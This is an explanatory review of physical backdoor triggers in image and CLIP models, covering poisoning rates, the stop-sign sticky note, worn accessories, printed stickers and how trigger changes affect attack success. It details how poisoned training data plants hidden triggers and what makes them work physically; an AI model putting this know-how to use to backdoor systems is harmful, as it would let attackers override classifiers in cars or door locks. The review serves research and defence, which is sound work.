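# Reliability of physical backdoor triggers under real lighting, viewing angle and distance

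## Physical triggers and how their success is measured

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign". A backdoor is a behaviour trained into the classifier that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern or object. The model then returns a label the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class, but otherwise works normally. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on attacks against object detectors, most research on backdoored classifiers has used digital triggers, which are pixels edited into an image file. Outside the laboratory, the trigger usually has to be a physical object in front of a camera, so its appearance in the image depends on the lighting, viewing angle and distance.

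The classic physical trigger is a yellow sticky note on a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. They copied some of the stop-sign photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained a model on the originals and the altered copies. The model labelled 90.3% of stop signs with a pasted square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

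The 90.3% is a share of many edited images, whereas the 95% is the model's confidence score for its answer to a single photograph. That photograph is the only reported test of the real sticky note, and the trigger worked.

### How poisoned images create a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, to shrink a penalty called the loss, which is large when the model's answers disagree with the labels. An attacker exploits this by adding images that carry both the trigger and the target label. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the quantity that training then minimises as a sum of two parts:

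total loss = (loss on the *n* clean images with their true labels) + (loss on the *m* poisoned images with the target label)

Clean stop signs still carry the label "stop", and the yellow square is the only consistent difference between them and the poisoned ones. The model can lower both parts of the loss by keeping its ordinary sign recognition and adding a detector for the square. Gu and colleagues found something like that detector in one of their traffic-sign models, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. A buyer who checks the model on ordinary test images will not notice the detector, because none of those images contains a square.

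The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger and the target label, *m*/(*n* + *m*) for *m* poisoned and *n* clean images. Papers differ slightly in how they calculate it. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to a full training set of handwritten digits, so when they report 10%, one in eleven images in the final set is poisoned.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. A data-only attacker can add training images but cannot control the training itself. Wenger and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who can inject only "a small number" of samples and does not know the model's weights or architecture. They needed to poison 15 to 25% of the training data, but because their training set held only about 430 clean photographs, this meant adding roughly 75 to 140 poisoned ones.

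A training-control attacker runs or alters the training process. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer sends out a model design, gets back trained weights, and accepts them if accuracy on ordinary images is high enough. The supplier can change the learning rate or even set weights by hand. For some of their digit-recognition backdoors, Gu and colleagues had to change training settings before the model would converge. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides this power into control of the model's parameters and control of the source code.

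An attacker using a physical trigger who controls training can alter each poisoned image differently every time the model trains on it, imitating a new distance, angle or light (transformation training). An attacker who controls only the data has to put that variety into the poisoned images in advance, without knowing whether it will be enough. The victim may unknowingly help, because routine methods of extending a small dataset also vary the poisoned photographs. Wenger and colleagues, acting as the victim, flipped their training images, both clean and poisoned, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width or height.

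### From the object to the model

NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The attacker controls the training data by poisoning it, and the test data by getting the trigger into the image that the model classifies.

An attacker adds a stamped trigger by editing the image file, which requires access to the file after the camera produces it and before the model receives it. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* that this requirement rules out real-time attacks. A photographed trigger is a real object captured by the camera. The attacker only has to wear it or leave it in view, but gives up control over the pixels.

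Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, call the route of a printed pattern "virtual-to-real-to-virtual" and note that it loses information on the way. Their subject is adversarial examples, patterns that an attacker computes to fool an honestly trained model, and not backdoors. The printing and the optics are the same for both. The sticky note's journey goes roughly like this:

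1. Choosing or printing the object. The yellow of a shop-bought note need not match the yellow of the square in the training images. If the attacker prints a pattern, the printer's resolution matters, and so does how well the paper or cloth holds ink. Somebody then has to put the thing in place, perhaps crooked or creased.
2. Light. The brightness and colour of the source, shadows, glare and weather change the note's colour and its contrast with the sign.
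3. Viewing geometry. Distance sets how many pixels the note covers. An oblique angle turns the square into a narrow trapezium, and a branch or a hand can hide part of it.
4. Lens and sensor. Poor focus and movement blur the edges, the sensor adds noise, and its resolution limits the detail.
5. Compression. Formats such as JPEG throw away some of the picture to save space or bandwidth.
6. Cropping and resizing. Software cuts out the sign or straightens the face, then scales the result to the size that the model accepts. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took their photographs with a 12-megapixel phone and used images of 224 by 224 pixels, about one 240th of the sensor's pixel count.
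7. The model. It receives a grid of numbers, and what is left of the note in that grid either is or is not close enough to the trigger from training.

Stamping skips nearly all of this, although a careful researcher can imitate parts of it. Gu and colleagues scaled their yellow square to the size of each sign, but they could not tilt it to match because their data did not record each sign's angle.

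### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey, define them as probabilities:

clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class ]

Here f is the model, x a test image, y its true label, and T the operation that adds the trigger to the image. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that it assigns to the target class. Neither measure means much alone. For example, a broken model that labels every image "speed limit" has an attack success rate of 100% if "speed limit" is the target class.

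Average accuracy can also obscure a large drop in a single class. Besides the yellow square, Gu and colleagues tried a small picture of a bomb as a trigger. It worked on 94.2% of stamped stop signs, and average clean accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Their success rates also cover only stop signs misclassified as speed-limit signs, whereas other papers count every class that might be misclassified as the target. Even models with no backdoor can have a success rate above zero. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues measured 10% in such models, presumably because one in ten of the people in their test photographs was the target.

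The bigger difficulty with a physical trigger is the T in the formula. For a stamp, T is a few lines of code that anyone can apply to every test image in exactly the same way. A physical object has to be photographed by a person, so the measured success rate applies to the photographs that person took, at those distances and in that weather. Abbasi and colleagues describe physical triggers as sensitive to placement, viewpoint and imaging quality, so a 90% success rate on well-lit, head-on portraits is a very different result from 90% on frames from a moving car.

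### Three ways to run the test

The trigger can be either a stamp or a real object in the training images, and either one in the test images. Three of these four combinations matter in practice.

The simplest test design adds the trigger digitally to both the training and the test images. The 90.3% for the yellow square comes from this design. So do Gu and colleagues' results on handwritten digits, where one bright pixel in the corner of the image was enough and the model failed to give the attacker's label in at most 0.09% of cases. These results show that a model can learn to associate a trigger with a label, but not that the trigger works when photographed, and a single bright pixel has no obvious physical counterpart. The same limitation applies to digital tests of triggers meant for the real world. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*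 (2025) gives an average success rate of 99.19% for classifiers trained on 500 images with a superimposed trigger, but the blending ratio of 0.2 to 0.4 left the trigger translucent, unlike a solid accessory on somebody's face.

In the second design, the trigger is stamped digitally onto training images, but the test images are photographs of a real object. This suits an attacker who can edit some of the training images but will later have to show the model a physical trigger. The Post-it on the stop sign is a simple example. In *BadCLIP++*, a recent and much more elaborate one, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) attacked models that match pictures with captions. They overlaid a pattern resembling a QR code at random positions in 0.3% of the training pairs, and report 99.99% success with stamped triggers and 65.03% in physical attacks. The gap is not always so wide. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues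 digitally pasted sunglasses and bandanas into training photographs, and the real items then worked about as well as the pasted ones.

The most laborious method is to photograph real triggers for both training and testing. For their main experiments, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, 2,670 of them with one of seven trigger objects such as sunglasses, a bandana or face stickers. They trained on some of the trigger photographs and tested on the rest. The test pictures therefore show the same people through the same phone camera as the training pictures, so a high score is little evidence that the trigger would work with a camera or in a setting missing from the training set. *CIS-BA* describes earlier work with a T-shirt as the trigger, in which the researchers also added photographs from situations where the attack had performed badly. Wenger, Bhattacharjee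 and colleagues avoided taking photographs by searching public image collections for objects that already appear together. An attacker could, for instance, relabel every table with a pencil on it as a chair, making the pencil the trigger.

### Success per photo and success per encounter

All of these rates are calculated per photograph. But a car takes many photographs as it approaches a sign, and the people inside care about the outcome of the whole approach.

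If a trigger works in 20% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it works at least once in ten frames is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For n independent frames with success chance p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. But consecutive frames are a fraction of a second apart and share nearly the same light, angle and distance, so the trigger's successes and failures tend to cluster. If ten frames are equivalent to only two independent ones, the chance of at least one success falls to 36%. If low sun spoils the trigger completely on four days out of five and it works in every frame on the fifth, the chance per approach is 20%.

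A per-frame rate can also lead readers to underestimate the per-encounter rate. If the trigger works only at close range, in the last two frames of every ten-frame approach, the per-frame rate is again 20%, but every approach contains a success. Readers therefore cannot convert a per-frame rate into a per-encounter rate unless the researchers also report which frames came from the same approach.

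An attack's success also depends on how the system combines frames. The attacker needs only one successful frame if a door unlocks at the first match, but at least six if the system takes a majority vote over ten frames. If each frame has an independent 20% chance of success, the attack wins that vote about 0.6% of the time.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial car models with adversarial stickers on signs. They did not test backdoors, but their finding also applies to backdoors because it concerns what the car does with the classifier's output. They showed each car a plain sign for one to three seconds, hid it, and waited for up to a minute. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory until the car had driven past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at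 every moment when the car might detect it, while making a false sign appear takes only one successful moment. In an example Wang and colleagues give, both attacks succeed in 50% of frames, but the success rate against the whole system is 0% for hiding and 100% for appearing. When they applied this rule to published attacks, some with reported success rates of around 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

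For the sticky note to succeed under this rule, the car must never register the stop sign and must register a speed-limit sign at least once. A backdoor that works in 90% of frames would very likely meet the second condition but could easily fail the first, leaving the car with two signs in memory for the same post. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding on the road, so it is unknown how a commercial system would resolve that conflict.

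## Success rates with stamped and photographed triggers

Published success rates for physical triggers range from 0% to 100% of photographs. In experiments first reported in 2020, Wenger and colleagues found that models mistook people wearing sunglasses, a bandana or dot stickers for the target person in more than 90% of photographs. In 2026, Liang and colleagues printed six triggers as stickers, and five of them each worked in fewer than 20% of photographs. Four of those five had worked in at least 88% of images when stamped onto them.

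Both teams call their tests physical, but Wenger and colleagues trained mostly on photographs of the real object, while Liang and colleagues trained on stamped images. In a 2026 comparison, researchers trained on both kinds of image and tested on the same real objects. Their results suggest that the difference in training images explains a large part of the gap.

### Seven worn objects

In a study presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2021, Wenger and colleagues used seven trigger objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined temporary face tattoo, a filled-in one, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Each of the ten volunteers posed for at least 40 photographs without a trigger and 144 with one.

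A few hundred photographs are too few to train a face-recognition network from scratch, so the team started with three networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet, already trained to recognise faces in large public collections. They replaced each network's final layer with one that identifies the ten volunteers and trained only the last two layers, a method called transfer learning. Each model had one trigger and one target person. The team repeated the process with each volunteer as the target and averaged the results.

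The real objects gave the success rates below when a quarter of the training images were poisoned. The figures in brackets are each model's clean accuracy. Models without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99 to 100%.

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
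| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

Wenger and colleagues summarise this as a success rate above 90% for every object except the earrings, but white tape on DenseNet also fell short, at 81%. Some of the backdoors also lowered accuracy on clean photographs. With dots or tattoos as the trigger, ResNet50 and DenseNet misidentified 7 to 10% of them, which the owner of a ten-person system would probably notice.

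Few attackers could poison a quarter of a dataset, so the team also tested a weaker attacker, who controls the photographs of the ten volunteers but not those of 65 public figures in the same training set. Only a quarter of the volunteers' photographs were poisoned. Sunglasses still triggered the backdoor in 100% of test photographs, the bandana in 98%, and the two tattoos in 97% and 99%. The success rate fell to 85% for dots and 68% for tape. In further tests with up to 500 people in the dataset, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

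### Why the earrings failed

The earrings were about as small as the tattoos, so size is unlikely to explain their lower success rate. Wenger and colleagues attribute it to their position. When they edited the photographs to move an earring to the middle of the face, its success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%, and clean accuracy returned to 100%. When they moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck, success fell to 81% and 72%, respectively. Heat maps of the image regions behind each answer supported this explanation, showing that the backdoored model still relied on facial features when the earrings were present. A network that has learned to tell faces apart probably makes little use of objects beside the face, and the team had left most of this network's layers unchanged.

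The 85% success rate for earrings on DenseNet is misleadingly high. That model's clean accuracy was only 63%, and Wenger and colleagues found that models with an earring backdoor tended to assign clean photographs to the target person too. They suggest that these models could not use the earrings and instead linked the target label to facial features that happened to be common in the poisoned photographs. If so, some of the attacks counted as successes would have worked without any earrings. With sunglasses at the neck, DenseNet similarly reached 100% attack success, but its clean accuracy dropped to 82%. A badly placed trigger can therefore lower either attack success or clean accuracy.

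### Printed stickers on fruit and crockery

Liang and colleagues attacked CLIP, which labels an image by choosing the closest caption from a list. The target label was "banana". They tested their new attack, BadCLIP++, and five earlier ones, including their previous attack, BadCLIP, and the pasted-patch method from *BadNets*.

The researchers printed each trigger as a sticker and put it on more than ten kinds of object, including apples, watermelons, cabbage, dishes and bottles of detergent. They photographed the objects with two phones, an iPhone 15 and a Mate 70. To make the conditions difficult, they rotated and slightly bent the stickers, changed the light, angle and distance, and partly covered some of the triggers. They did not retrain the models on any of these photographs.

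The success rate of BadNets fell from 97.00% with stamped triggers to 17.86% with printed ones. The rate also fell for TrojVQA (98.25% to 16.00%), BadEncoder (88.97% to 0%) and BadCLIP (98.81% to 0%). BadCLIP++ fell less, from 99.99% to 65.03%. The remaining attack, VLTrojan, also had a 0% success rate with printed triggers, but it had worked on only 2.69% of stamped images, so its failure has little to do with printing.

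The printer and camera may not account for all of these drops. Clean accuracy was about 59% in the stamped test, which used ImageNet's thousand categories, and about 75% in the printed test, so the two sets of pictures were not equally hard. The list of possible labels may also have differed. Easier pictures could make the true label harder to override, and a shorter list could make an accidental "banana" prediction more likely. These figures therefore don't show how much of BadNets' 79-point drop is due to the sticker itself.

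The ranking of the printed attacks is more trustworthy than the size of the drops in success rate, because clean accuracy in the printed test was nearly the same for all six (75.2 to 75.6%). Liang and colleagues do not report how many photographs they took. If 65.03% is a simple share of photographs, they took at least 143, since no smaller total produces that figure after rounding. They also write that BadCLIP works from some viewpoints, which contradicts their reported rate of 0.00%.

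### Pasted and real versions of the same object

The clearest way to test whether stamped training images cause low success rates is to keep the real object in the test and change only how it enters the training data. Wenger and colleagues did part of this with sunglasses and bandanas. They photographed the accessories against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them into training images, then trained models at poisoning rates from 0 to 40% with five target people. The real items worked about as well as the pasted ones, so they concluded that an attacker does not need photographs of the real object.

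Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), got a very different result. They collected 9,790 photographs of ten volunteers with seven trigger objects, and 1,406 photographs of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. For each trigger they chose one source class, such as a particular volunteer, and one target class. They poisoned 26 to 30 training images, less than 0.3% of the total. In one version they stamped a picture of the object onto images of the source class, and in the other they used photographs of the source class with the real object. The test images in both versions showed the real object.

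They also trained each model in two ways, adjusting either the final layer alone or all layers of a pretrained network. The success rates below are averages over three runs.

| Trigger | Final layer, stamped training images | Final layer, photographed | All layers, stamped | All layers, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 72.7% | 99.3% | 17.3% | 99.5% |
| Fake beard | 85.7% | 99.7% | 59.5% | 100.0% |
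| Tennis ball | 72.6% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 73.0% |
| Phone | 35.0% | 77.9% | 1.2% | 56.4% |

Training on photographed triggers gave higher success rates than training on stamped ones in all eight comparisons, often by a large margin. Dao and colleagues attribute the gap to memorisation. The stamp is a static trigger, with the same pixels in every poisoned image, so the model learns that exact pattern as a shortcut to the target label. A real tennis ball varies in size, shape and colour between photographs and never reproduces the pattern exactly.

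Dao and colleagues drew their poisoned images from half of the trigger photographs but tested on all of them, so the models trained on photographs were tested partly on images from their training data. But this overlap is too small to explain the results. If the cat photographs divide evenly among the three objects, there are about 470 for each object. Removing 30 photographs the model had memorized from the phone test would lower its success rate from 56.4% to about 53%, still far above 1.2%.

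Pasted sunglasses probably worked so well for Wenger and colleagues partly because the teams trained different amounts of the network. Adjusting all layers instead of only the final one cut the success rate of stamped sunglasses from 72.7% to 17.3% but left that of photographed ones above 99%, whereas Wenger and colleagues adjusted only two layers. The unchanged part of a face network probably responds similarly to pasted and worn sunglasses, while a network that can change in every layer can learn to detect the exact pixels of the pasted image. Wenger and colleagues also used more poisoned images, well over a hundred at the higher rates, and rotated and shifted them during training. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

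The training images do not have to show the trigger. In one attack, Dao and colleagues slightly altered correctly labelled photographs of the target class so that training on them would have much the same effect as training on mislabelled photographs of the real trigger. With all layers trained, the most successful version worked in 99.1% of test photographs for the sunglasses, 100% for the beard, 75.3% for the tennis ball and 61.5% for the phone. Those rates match or slightly exceed the results with visible, photographed triggers. The team calculated the alterations from varied photographs of the real object, so some of that variety reaches the model even though the object does not appear in the training images.

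This attack depends heavily on knowing the victim's network. In a separate test with the tennis ball, changes computed for ResNet18 had a success rate of 81.5% on ResNet18, but 0.4% on MobileNet and 0% on VGG11. Computing the changes for several networks at once removed most of this dependence.

### Glasses on unfamiliar faces

In the earliest test with worn objects, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that edited images alone were not enough for one of their attacks, which also needed real photographs in the training data. The edited images showed the glasses used as the trigger only as a faint, translucent overlay, so that a person checking the data would be less likely to notice them.

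The team photographed five friends from five angles, first in black sunglasses and then in red-framed reading glasses, which gave 50 photographs. For each test, they set aside one person's five photographs in one pair of glasses and poisoned the training data with the other four people's 20 photographs in that pair, plus up to 180 edited images. The model had to recognise 1,283 people, and its training data did not include the face of the person in the test.

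With the sunglasses, the success rate reached 100% for two of the five people after 20 real and 20 edited images. It stayed below 100% for the other three even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less reliable, although the success rate reached at least 20% for every person after 80 poisoned images. Each person had five test photographs, so 20% is a single photograph. Wenger and colleagues call these results "mixed", and the sample is too small to support a more precise conclusion.

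Chen and colleagues also counted an answer only if the model gave it a probability above 85%, as a door lock might. This rule was stricter than that of most later researchers, who would count a photograph as a success even if it only narrowly tipped the model towards the target person.

The physical attack worked better, and needed fewer poisoned images, when the glasses in the edited images were opaque. Abbasi and colleagues describe this as a persistent tradeoff in research on blended triggers, where hiding the trigger better often makes it more fragile under physical changes. Even with opaque glasses, the attack's success rate for one person wearing the reading glasses was only 40% with 200 poisoned images on a network that the team had trained from scratch. For the same person, it reached 80% with 40 poisoned images on a pretrained network with only the final layer adjusted. This difference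 matches the pattern in Dao and colleagues' results, but across all five people the attack worked about equally well on the two networks.

### Trigger size, position and familiar photographs

Larger triggers are easier to learn when poisoned images are scarce. In Chen and colleagues' stamped tests, faint purple sunglasses passed 90% after 57 poisoned images, whereas thin black frames needed about ten times as many to do as well. Dots and tape were also the triggers that did worse when Wenger and colleagues limited the attacker to ten people out of 75. The stamp in BadCLIP++ covered about 0.5% of each training image, far less than a pair of sunglasses covers in a portrait, which may partly explain its lower physical success rate. But small tattoos reached 95 to 99% in Wenger and colleagues' main experiment, and size cannot explain why Dao and colleagues got both 17.3% and 99.5% from the same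 sunglasses.

Faces may also be an easier test. In a portrait, sunglasses cover the eyes and take up a similar share of the picture, and software that crops and straightens the face makes their position and size even more consistent. A tennis ball, however, can lie anywhere around a cat. When Dao and colleagues trained all layers on photographs of the real trigger, the face triggers worked in at least 99.5% of test photographs, but the ball and the phone worked in only 73.0% and 56.4%. The two tasks used different networks and datasets, so position was not the only difference. Still, the result fits with Liang and colleagues' results for stickers, which could appear anywhere on an object.

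Wenger and colleagues report a result that seems to point the other way, a success rate of about 90% with a yellow smiley sticker on everyday objects such as mugs, backpacks and running shoes. The clean pictures came from ImageNet, while the team took all the sticker photographs in their own surroundings. A model could therefore tell the two groups apart by background or camera, without using the sticker. Photographs of the same objects without a sticker would have shown whether this happened, but the team does not report any.

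Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, object that Wenger and colleagues tested only under ideal conditions, with people facing the camera at a suitable distance, and that the test photographs were extremely similar to the poisoned training photographs. In their own tests under harder conditions, an ordinary backdoor worked less than 11% of the time, while one trained with their proposed method worked 82% of the time.

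Wenger and colleagues describe a wide range of indoor and outdoor settings with different backgrounds, but in the same paper they call their images "mostly straight-on, well-lit headshots". Both descriptions can be true if the backgrounds varied while the pose and the light on the face mostly did not. In that case, the criticism holds for angle, distance and lighting. The team added blur, noise and compression to test images, but these edits cannot show what happens when a person turns away or steps into shadow.

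The complaint about near-identical photographs is weaker, because two of Wenger and colleagues' experiments partly avoid the problem. In one, the models were trained on pasted accessories, with no photographs of anyone wearing the real ones, but still responded to the real ones. In the other, the team filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting with a different phone, and measured a success rate of 95% on faces extracted from the video. However, the model had already been trained on these volunteers' faces. The team also calls these "a few small experiments" and doesn't say how many frames it used, so the 95% may rest on very few independent observations.

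Chen and colleagues' test is the only one here that clearly kept the test person's face out of the training data, and its results varied widely from person to person. The unfamiliar faces may explain this variation, but so could the tiny sample and the faint triggers used in training. A larger test with unfamiliar people, photographed in a new place with a new camera, would show how much the rates above 90% depend on familiar faces.

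The table below compares the main tests. Dao and colleagues' rates are for models with all layers trained, and their image counts are estimates that assume an even split between people and objects.

| Study | Training trigger | Test trigger | Conditions | Number of images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Photographed and faintly stamped glasses | Photographed | Unfamiliar face, five angles | 50 photographs, 5 per test | Sunglasses: 100% for two of five people, lower for three |
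| Wenger and colleagues | Photographed, six objects on the face | Photographed | Same people and phone, mostly frontal | 2,670 trigger photographs including earrings, shared between training and test | 81–100% |
| Wenger and colleagues | Photographed earrings | Photographed | As above | Included in the 2,670 | 58–85% |
| Wenger and colleagues | Stamped sunglasses and bandana | Photographed | Same people | Not reported | Close to the rate for stamped test images |
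| Wenger and colleagues | Photographed bandana | Video frames | Same people, new setting and phone | Not reported | 95% |
| Dao and colleagues | Stamped sunglasses and beard | Photographed | One volunteer per trigger | About 140 per trigger | 17.3% and 59.5% |
| Dao and colleagues | Photographed sunglasses and beard | Photographed | As above, with some training images in the test | About 140 per trigger | 99.5% and 100% |
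| Dao and colleagues | Stamped tennis ball and phone | Photographed | Cats, object in varying positions | About 470 per trigger | 26.6% and 1.2% |
| Dao and colleagues | Photographed tennis ball and phone | Photographed | As above, with some training images in the test | About 470 per trigger | 73.0% and 56.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | Stamped patches | Stamped | ImageNet pictures | Not reported | BadNets 97.00%, TrojVQA 98.25%, BadCLIP 98.81%, BadCLIP++ 99.99% |
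| Liang and colleagues | Stamped patches | Photographed stickers | More than ten kinds of object, two phones, varied light, angle and distance | Not reported | BadNets 17.86%, TrojVQA 16.00%, BadCLIP 0%, BadCLIP++ 65.03% |

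## How a backdoored model responds to a changed trigger

When every poisoned training image carries an identical stamp, the stamp's colour, size, position and exact pixels all predict the target class equally well. A model that reacts to any yellow patch can have the same training loss as one that reacts only to a particular yellow patch in one corner, so training does not favour the more tolerant rule. Testing the model with a changed trigger is the only way to tell which rule it has learned. If Dao and colleagues are right that their models memorised the stamp's exact pixels, even small changes to the stamp should affect the backdoor.

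In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), Li, Zhai and colleagues observed that most attacks used a static trigger, and that these became unreliable when the trigger in the test images differed from the one in training. The team measured this effect in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) by changing one property of the trigger at a time.

### Moving and darkening a small patch

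Li and colleagues describe a trigger by its location and its appearance. The location is the position of the bottom-right pixel of the smallest box that contains the whole trigger. The appearance is the colour and arrangement of the trigger's pixels. The two are independent, since a researcher can move a patch without recolouring it.

Researchers trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels in a corner of the image. With the square in its original place, the attack succeeded on 100% of test images. Moving it by two or three pixels reduced the success rate to below 50%.

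The models probably learned the corner as part of the trigger, because the training images showed the square only there. This is a little surprising, since both networks are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and so might be expected to recognise the square anywhere. But such networks also shrink the image as it passes through the layers and usually surround it with a border of zeros, so later layers can learn where a pattern lies.

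To test the effect of appearance, Li and colleagues left the square in place and changed the value of its grey pixels, originally 128 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Darkening them cut the success rate sharply, while brightening them made little difference. Because the black pixels stayed black, darkening the grey ones also lowered the trigger's contrast, and brightening them raised it. The result therefore reflects contrast within the trigger at least as much as brightness. It does not show that a trigger would still work under a brighter lamp, which would lighten the black parts too.

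### A face trigger under many kinds of change

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, tested a much wider range of changes on a larger trigger. They used a backdoored version of the VGG-Face network, which recognises 2,622 people. Another research team had released this version after computing a square, patterned trigger from the original network and retraining the network on images containing it. The backdoored model identified about 75% of clean photographs correctly, three percentage points less than the original.

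Pasquini and Böhme added the trigger to each photograph with a blending formula, applied separately to every pixel and colour channel:

new value = (1 − λ·o) × face value + λ·o × trigger value

Here o is the trigger's opacity at that point, from 0 to 1, and λ is an overall opacity, set to 0.7. Inside the square, where o is 1, each pixel is 30% face and 70% trigger. If the face pixel has a value of 200 and the trigger pixel 50, the result is 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 50 = 95.

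With the trigger unchanged, the success rate was 0.89 on one photograph of each of the 2,622 people the model knew, and close to 1.0 on 1,000 photographs of strangers. Unfamiliar faces seem to interfere less with the trigger, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain why Chen and colleagues' glasses worked on some people and not others.

The researchers then altered the trigger before blending it in, without changing the rest of the photograph. For most changes, the attack's success rate fell steadily as the change got stronger, and the model went back to identifying the real person.

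| Change to the trigger | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|
| Rotating or slanting it | Fell about equally in both directions |
| Resizing it | Fell much more when the trigger shrank than when it grew |
| Shifting it | Generally fell, with small peaks every 8 pixels, but rose for shifts towards the centre of the image |
| Covering the upper-left or inner part | Fell much faster than when random pixels were missing |
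| Covering the lower-right or outer part | Fell about as fast as when random pixels were missing |
| Raising contrast or opacity | Rose |
| Brightening or darkening it | Fell about equally in both directions |
| Smoothing it with a median filter, or fading it to grey | Fell as the change got stronger |
| Changing its sharpness | Almost none |

Geometric changes and partial covering limited the attack most. When the same share of pixels was missing, losing the upper left or the middle of the square weakened the attack far more than losing its outer edge. Pasquini and Böhme note that the upper-left part may matter because it often covers part of the face in the photograph. If so, removing that corner would weaken the trigger and also expose some of the facial detail the model uses to identify the person.

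Pasquini and Böhme changed the brightness of the whole trigger and not just its lighter pixels, which is probably why brightness had a different effect than in Li and colleagues' test. Higher contrast raised the success rate in Pasquini and Böhme's test but made little difference in Li and colleagues', where the original trigger already worked every time. Pasquini and Böhme speculate that the network's early layers cancel out changes in sharpness, because sharpening is a simple filter of the kind those layers apply.

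The success rate never fell below one half when the change to the trigger was too small to see. The backdoor was therefore less brittle than the one in Li and colleagues' models. However, these tests make a physical trigger look more reliable than it is, because Pasquini and Böhme always blended the altered trigger into an otherwise unchanged photograph, whereas a real shadow or a turn of the head changes the face and the trigger together.

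### Peaks every eight pixels

The peaks in the shifting test are small, but they illustrate how precisely a model can learn a static trigger. JPEG compression divides an image into a grid of 8×8-pixel blocks and simplifies each block separately. The trigger was originally offset from the grid lines by one pixel to the right and one pixel down. The success rate peaked at shifts of 0, 8, 16 and so on, which preserve that offset, rather than at the shift that would align the trigger with the grid.

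Pasquini and Böhme suggest that JPEG compression may cause the peaks. Yet when they did not save each altered photograph as a JPEG, the success rate changed by less than two percentage points at every shift, and usually by less than one. The attack succeeded very slightly more often without this compression. The final save therefore cannot explain large peaks, but the original photographs were already JPEGs and may have carried traces of the compression grid.

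The network itself could also produce the pattern. VGG networks halve the image's width and height several times, and a shift of eight pixels leaves the trigger in the same position relative to the first three halvings. Nobody has distinguished this explanation from the one based on compression. Either way, somebody holding up a printed trigger cannot place it to the nearest pixel, so the peaks would average out.

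### Success without the trigger

The square's position relative to the face also mattered. Pasquini and Böhme sorted the photographs by whether the square missed the face, touched its edge, or also covered the mouth. The attack worked best when the square missed the face.

But the photographs in that group mostly show small faces, which were harder for the network to identify. The original network, with no backdoor, identified only 54% of them, compared with 97 to 98% of the others. With no trigger in the picture, the backdoored model assigned 32% of them to the target person, versus 3% and 6% in the other two groups. Some of the apparent advantage of a trigger beside the face therefore comes from mistakes the model would have made anyway.

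The same problem is worse in the second model tested, which estimates a person's age range and is backdoored to answer "0–2". The attack's success rate started below 85% and never dropped below 40%, even with the trigger completely covered. The model classified only 55% of clean photographs correctly before the attack, and after poisoning nearly all its mistakes were "0–2" answers. A reader who saw only the 60% success rate for a half-covered trigger could easily credit the trigger with successes that didn't need it.

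The age model otherwise responded much like the face model, with two exceptions. Covering one part of the trigger weakened it about as much as covering any other part of the same size, and moving the trigger towards the centre did not make it more effective. In the face model, it mattered which part was covered, and moving the trigger towards the centre helped. These two effects seem specific to the face model or its photographs, so an attacker could not count on them elsewhere.

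### Printed triggers in front of a webcam

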